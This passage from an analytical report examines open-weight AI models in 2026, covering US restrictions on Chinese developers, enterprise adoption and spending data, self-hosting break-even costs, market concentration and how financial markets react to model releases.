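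Governments could also end the releases. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could close the best open models to the rest of the world, regardless of what their developers wanted.

### The American debate over Chinese models

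The US government considered restrictions on Chinese AI well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for exports to those labs. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all four.

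In June 2026 a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's (2026) *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. K3 revived the argument a month later. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times investigation that found senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

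The companies' positions largely matched what they sell. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security, while executives at NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two labs would lock in their lead. OpenAI told the paper that both open and closed models have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

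Supporters of restrictions on Chinese models make an economic argument as well as a security one. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that cheap Chinese models displace American open-source developers. It opposes an immediate ban, partly because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and proposes published tests first, followed by limits on particular developers or uses. Testing first could make any restriction less arbitrary, but removing cheap Chinese models would raise costs for the American firms that now build on them.

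By late July the administration was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could support action against Chinese companies alone. The AI framework that the White House agreed in August covers closed models that companies voluntarily submit before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, but leaves the question of Chinese ones unresolved.

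No general ban followed. By mid-October, Zhou found, the government had not put the accused developers on the Entity List over distillation, and Congress was concentrating on what the government itself buys. Two proposals would have gone furthest:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", along with software built on them.
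- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon prohibit models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. It would also cover models that others derive from them by fine-tuning or distillation.

Neither had become law. The rule on derived models matters most for smaller developers, because it would also cover products that American firms build on Chinese models and sell under their own names. Senator Cotton's office published a letter complaining about such products, including Cursor's Kimi-based coding agent, which defence contractors use, and Airbnb's Qwen chatbot. A start-up that wanted government customers would have to choose from a shorter and weaker list of base models, and might avoid Chinese models even before any law passed.

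On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP. US officials had accused one such firm, Moonshot, of using chips in Thailand. American companies can keep using existing Chinese models, but the rule may make the next ones more expensive for developers such as Moonshot to train.

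### Why a contract is easier to ban than a download

A closed model is easier for a government to stop than an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off for everyone once people have downloaded it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

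The law is also less clear about downloads. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who served in the Biden administration, on whether courts would let the government ban the use of open weights. He suggests that courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information rather than a service that the government can control.

Z.ai is already on the Entity List, yet the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. The list controls what Americans send to a company, so it doesn't stop them from downloading the company's models. Listing a company can still make American firms nervous, which is probably why officials considered it.

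A contract makes it much easier for the government to intervene. Under the ICTS rule, the Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies controlled by foreign adversaries. It used that power in 2024 to ban Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker, and in January 2025 against Chinese connected-vehicle technology. A host that pays Moonshot a share of its sales could hardly deny that a transaction was taking place. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, paying it would be an obvious breach. The government would also need to watch only a few large cloud companies, whose payments leave records, instead of everyone with a copy of the weights.

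The licence clause that helps Moonshot pay for its next model also makes it easier for the US government to shut the company out of American clouds. That matters for other developers that copy the licence, although American ones such as Meta face no similar threat at home.

If Washington banned only the contracts, K3 would disappear from the large American clouds, but a company that had downloaded the weights could still use them internally. Few companies could do this, because K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs expensive machines to run. Some hosts with less than $20 million in revenue might also keep selling it, if they could find the machines and the government did not extend the ban to them. Smaller firms that rely on a large host would lose access first, while a large company with its own data centre could keep using it.

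## What buyers and smaller developers do with open models

Until 2026 most buyers made little use of open models, even when hosts sold them cheaply. The most detailed record comes from Nagle and Yue, who collected OpenRouter's daily figures for each model from May to September 2025, including the tokens it processed and the prices its hosts charged. They matched the models to their scores on GPQA, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and LM Arena (blind votes by users).

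Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. A million tokens cost $1.86 on average from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one. The open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA. Open developers took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed score on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones, although the estimate is statistically weak in some versions of the calculation. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA (75% to 67%) and LiveCodeBench (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 still handled far more tokens.

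### How the $24.8 billion estimate works

Pairs like this one led Nagle and Yue to estimate what buyers could have saved in 2025.

1. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a test and cost less.
2. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and charged the open price. Otherwise they changed nothing.
3. OpenRouter's bill for those 14 weeks fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on whether they chose the cheapest, the highest-scoring or the best-value replacement. The median was 70.6%.
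4. They applied that percentage to $35.1 billion, a figure for the whole 2025 market that they derived from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

With larger estimates of the market, the saving could reach $48 billion. The fourth step is the weakest, because OpenRouter handled only about 0.3% to 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate is cautious because people who use a service built for switching should be more willing than others to try open models.

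Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the figure leaves out the cost of switching. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts and software to one model. Some buyers want a large supplier they can hold to a contract, and some worry about Chinese developers. Others wrongly believe, for instance, that using an open model makes their data public. Buyers could also have got part of the saving by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

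A low price per token can also make a model look cheaper than it is per task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on different models. Kimi K3's tokens were 70% cheaper than Claude Fable 5's, but K3 generated a lot of them, so the full set of tests cost only 57% less ($2,437 against $5,631). K3 was also less than half as fast.

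The $24.8 billion therefore probably includes some waste, but buyers probably paid a good deal of it for things that prices and test scores don't measure.

### Open models' share of use in 2026

Usage on OpenRouter has since changed a lot. In one week around June 2026, open models processed 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could assign to a named open or closed model. In August, eight of the ten most used models were open. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

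Closed models' usage on OpenRouter grew even as their share fell. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI went from 64% of the marketplace's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their weekly volume rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion over the same period, because the whole marketplace grew about 110-fold.

OpenRouter is still a small and unusual part of the market. Software agents generated 80% of its tokens, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on company spending on AI. An agent that rereads the same files all night can use more tokens than a large office, and its owner has a strong reason to choose a cheap model. Token counts therefore give a lot of weight to bulk work.

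Menlo's data on companies looks quite different. It commissioned a survey of about 400 American decision-makers in September 2026, who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. Over the previous year, open models' share of company tokens had risen from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending on models had fallen from 6% to 4%, as 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports. The average price of a million open tokens had dropped from $0.45 to $0.13 (财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026)), and closed ones cost about $0.70. These prices account for almost the whole difference between use and spending:

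(19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 2.5 ÷ 59.2 = 4.2%

Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so its choice of figures deserves some caution. But other companies that can see their customers' traffic also find that use of open models is well ahead of the revenue those models earn. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a service that, like OpenRouter, passes requests to many models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives a figure for companies that use the data platform Databricks.

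| Data | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter (Tunguz) | One week around June 2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| US companies (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks customers (Blake) | November 2026 | 31% | Not given |

Vercel's percentages are approximate because it counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open and values every request at the developer's list price.

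Much of the traffic to open models seems to come from a minority of companies. Open models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's service in June, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Among businesses that paid for AI, the share paying for a platform that serves open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending (Fortune, 2026). Surveys may miss some use, since 27% of the organisations that responded in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

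### Spending became more concentrated

Menlo also estimated how companies divide their spending on access to models. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of

2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

The remaining sellers could add at most 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. By this measure, the market became much more concentrated in the same year that open models nearly doubled their share of use. Its score is also more than three times Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150, which came from usage on OpenRouter. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) had already described an "emerging oligopoly", based on another investor's survey of 100 large companies.

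Inertia explains some of this. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that in mid-2025 only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. But inertia is a weaker explanation on Vercel's service, where changing models takes one line of code. In July 2026, three in four of its larger customers changed at least a tenth of their model mix. Anthropic still received 65% of the spending while handling 30% of the tokens, so these customers apparently thought Claude was worth over four times its rivals' average price per token.

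Buyers gave the low-cost work to open models. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to about a quarter in July, but its share of spending barely changed. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, said open models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on the company's tests of office tasks (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

Developers of open models can earn more by competing for harder work. Open models' share of Vercel's spending more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The higher prices help developers pay for their next models, but customers save less.

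### From trial to production

Spending on open models may also lag behind interest because developers who use them are less likely to have them in production than those who use closed models. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Only 51% of those who used open models had any in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

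This 12-point gap is smaller across all the developers, of whom about 40% had an open model in production (51% of 79%) and 45% a closed one (63% of 71%). The survey also counts each developer once, whether they build a small internal tool or a product with a million users, which partly explains why it shows near-equality while spending is so lopsided.

Developers most often named the first four problems in this table when asked what made open models difficult. Poor performance, in the last row, was one of the least common complaints.

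| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |

Compute cost is developers' most common concern by only one percentage point, and in some regions more of them worry about security, especially in South Asia (39%). Cost also does little to explain who stops using open models. Mozilla found that former users were no more likely than current users to complain about cost, but were more likely to mention operational problems.

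Large companies do not seem to find open models much easier to deploy than small ones do. Among businesses using closed models, 54% of small ones and 73% of large ones had them in production, but for open models the shares were 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that the problem is missing tools, since large firms have the money and staff. That is plausible, but large firms' stricter legal and security reviews could also hold back open models.

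### Renting by the token or running a server

Compute cost matters most to a company that runs the model itself. A host charges a price p per million tokens, whereas a company's own server costs a fixed amount F per month, however little it does. The server is cheaper when the company uses more than

F ÷ p

million tokens a month, as long as the server can process that many.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and a computer has to keep them in fast memory to run the model. An eight-GPU server with NVIDIA's B200 chips has at most about 1.54 terabytes, which is slightly too little even before counting the working memory each user's request needs. A company would therefore need two such servers, or one with newer chips that have more memory.

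Willison ran Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop in November 2026. The model takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on one data-centre GPU, or 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a gaming card.

The table uses the earlier price of $2.99 per GPU-hour and 730 hours a month. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the table assumes the company uses ten input tokens for each output token. The small model rents at Menlo's average price for open models. The gaming card is in a $3,600 computer that lasts three years and draws 0.4 kilowatts, with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

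| | Kimi K3 | 27B model, data-centre GPU | 27B model, gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 16 B200 GPUs | One GPU | One 24 GB card |
| Cost per month | $34,900 | $2,180 | $158 |
| Host's price per million tokens | $4.09 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Break-even use per month | 8.5 billion tokens | 16.8 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
| Speed needed day and night | 3,200 tokens a second | 6,400 tokens a second | 460 tokens a second |

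At K3's break-even point, the servers would generate about 295 tokens a second and process the rest as input. Taboga reports that K3 generates 32.9 tokens a second for one user, so nine simultaneous users around the clock would be enough to break even. If an average exchange uses 10,000 tokens of input and output, break-even requires about 28,000 exchanges a day. A large company could reach this, but few small ones could. The true break-even point is probably higher, because B200s are likely to cost more than $2.99 an hour and hosts often discount text they have just processed.

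Running the small model yourself is harder to justify on cost because hosts charge so little for its tokens. To break even, the data-centre GPU would have to process 6,400 tokens a second without a pause, more than three times the 2,000 a second in the earlier example with 40 users. The gaming card is more likely to break even, but only if it has many requests to process at once.

In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of the enterprises running AI in production said that the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. A server that is idle half the time must work twice as fast in the other half to break even. Staff costs of $10,000 a month would raise K3's break-even from 8.5 billion tokens to 11 billion, and that of the small model on a data-centre GPU from 16.8 billion to 94 billion, which is more than one GPU could plausibly process.

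Saving money is rarely a good reason for a company to run a small model itself. Better reasons are keeping sensitive data in-house, fine-tuning the model heavily, or being able to leave a supplier. The company also gives up some quality. Mozilla found that on 1 September, the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

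### Who gains at each layer

Because most companies do better renting, hosts get most of the demand for open models, but there is little money to share. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) puts the use of open models in Menlo's data at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million tokens, that is $377 million a month, or $4.5 billion a year, for all hosts and developers combined. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was more than 14 times as much. Some hosts must also pay the developer a share, as with Kimi K3.

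Companies between models and users have benefited from openness, but large firms have bought two of the most important. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion, and that NVIDIA paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face in September. Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from NVIDIA earlier. The purchase gave NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, the main site for publishing open models and llama.cpp's core team.

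Chip makers and cloud companies earn money whichever model wins. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while cheap open models spread. Taboga calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that total demand rises. Demand from closed labs must also explain much of the rise, so it shows that open models did not shrink NVIDIA's market, but not that they caused its growth.

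Open models give start-ups a base model that they could not afford to train. Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. But most companies do not adapt models substantially. In Menlo's data, the share of AI developers who do their own post-training rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and 91% of those developers relied on an outside partner, as Cursor did with the model host Fireworks.

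Coding is the largest application market and shows how hard it is for start-ups to keep their market share. Menlo estimates that spending on coding tools made by companies other than the frontier labs grew 2.9-fold in a year to $10 billion. Spending on the labs' own tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, raising their share from under a quarter to about 70%. Taboga notes that xAI has acquired Cursor's data on how developers work.

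Very few companies make the base models that others adapt. Moonshot's Kimi accounted for 61% of American companies' spending on open models, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Z.ai's GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Qwen with 3%. Those shares give a concentration index of about 4,100, almost the same as for all models together. Qwen's 3% share also shows that a developer may earn little from a model that thousands of people build on, although Alibaba hopes to make its money from cloud services.

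### How investors react to open releases

Share prices give some idea of which companies investors expect to lose from a strong open model. Taboga compared closing prices on the first and last days of the periods around the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
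| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not listed | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga argues that R1 looked cheap to train, which made investors doubt future demand for chips. K3 came with no claim of cheap training and sold at close to frontier prices, so investors saw it as one more supplier. The main losers after K3 were Z.ai and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have no large cloud or advertising business behind them. Alibaba has such a business, and its share price hardly moved.

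If this is right, open developers compete most directly with each other, and a strong new open model may make it harder for the others to raise money. But Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the releases from that of other news. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Moonshot had also not yet published K3's weights, so investors were reacting to a capable rival and a promise to publish them.

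Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at many more releases and at US government bonds instead of shares. He took 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025 and followed bond yields, the returns investors demand for lending, from 15 business days before each release to 15 after. The calculation explains the change in yield on day t as

Δyₜ = μ + Σ αₛOₜ,ₛ + Σ βₛCₜ,ₛ + εₜ

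Here Oₜ,ₛ is the number of open models that came out s business days before day t (after it, if s is negative), and Cₜ,ₛ is the same for closed models. The usual daily trend is μ, and εₜ is everything else. The 31 values of αₛ add up to the total movement around an open release, and the values of βₛ add up to the total around a closed one. Estimating both together matters because the 47 windows of 31 days overlap so much that an average day falls within about two of them.

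Björkegren found that yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The two movements roughly cancelled out when he pooled all the releases. He also repeated the analysis with 5,000 random sets of dates, different windows and some releases left out. The fall around closed releases and the difference between closed and open releases held up fairly well, but the rise around open releases was sometimes too small to distinguish from the trend. Neither the models' test scores nor, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese explained the pattern.

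One of Björkegren's possible explanations is that open models let a wider range of firms invest in AI, which increases borrowing and pushes up bond yields. That would fit the idea that openness spreads investment beyond the largest companies, but changed beliefs about growth or catastrophic risk could produce the same pattern. The method also assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that affects bonds. In 2023 and 2024, shares in NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences were not statistically significant, and for Google and Amazon the difference reversed when he included 2025.
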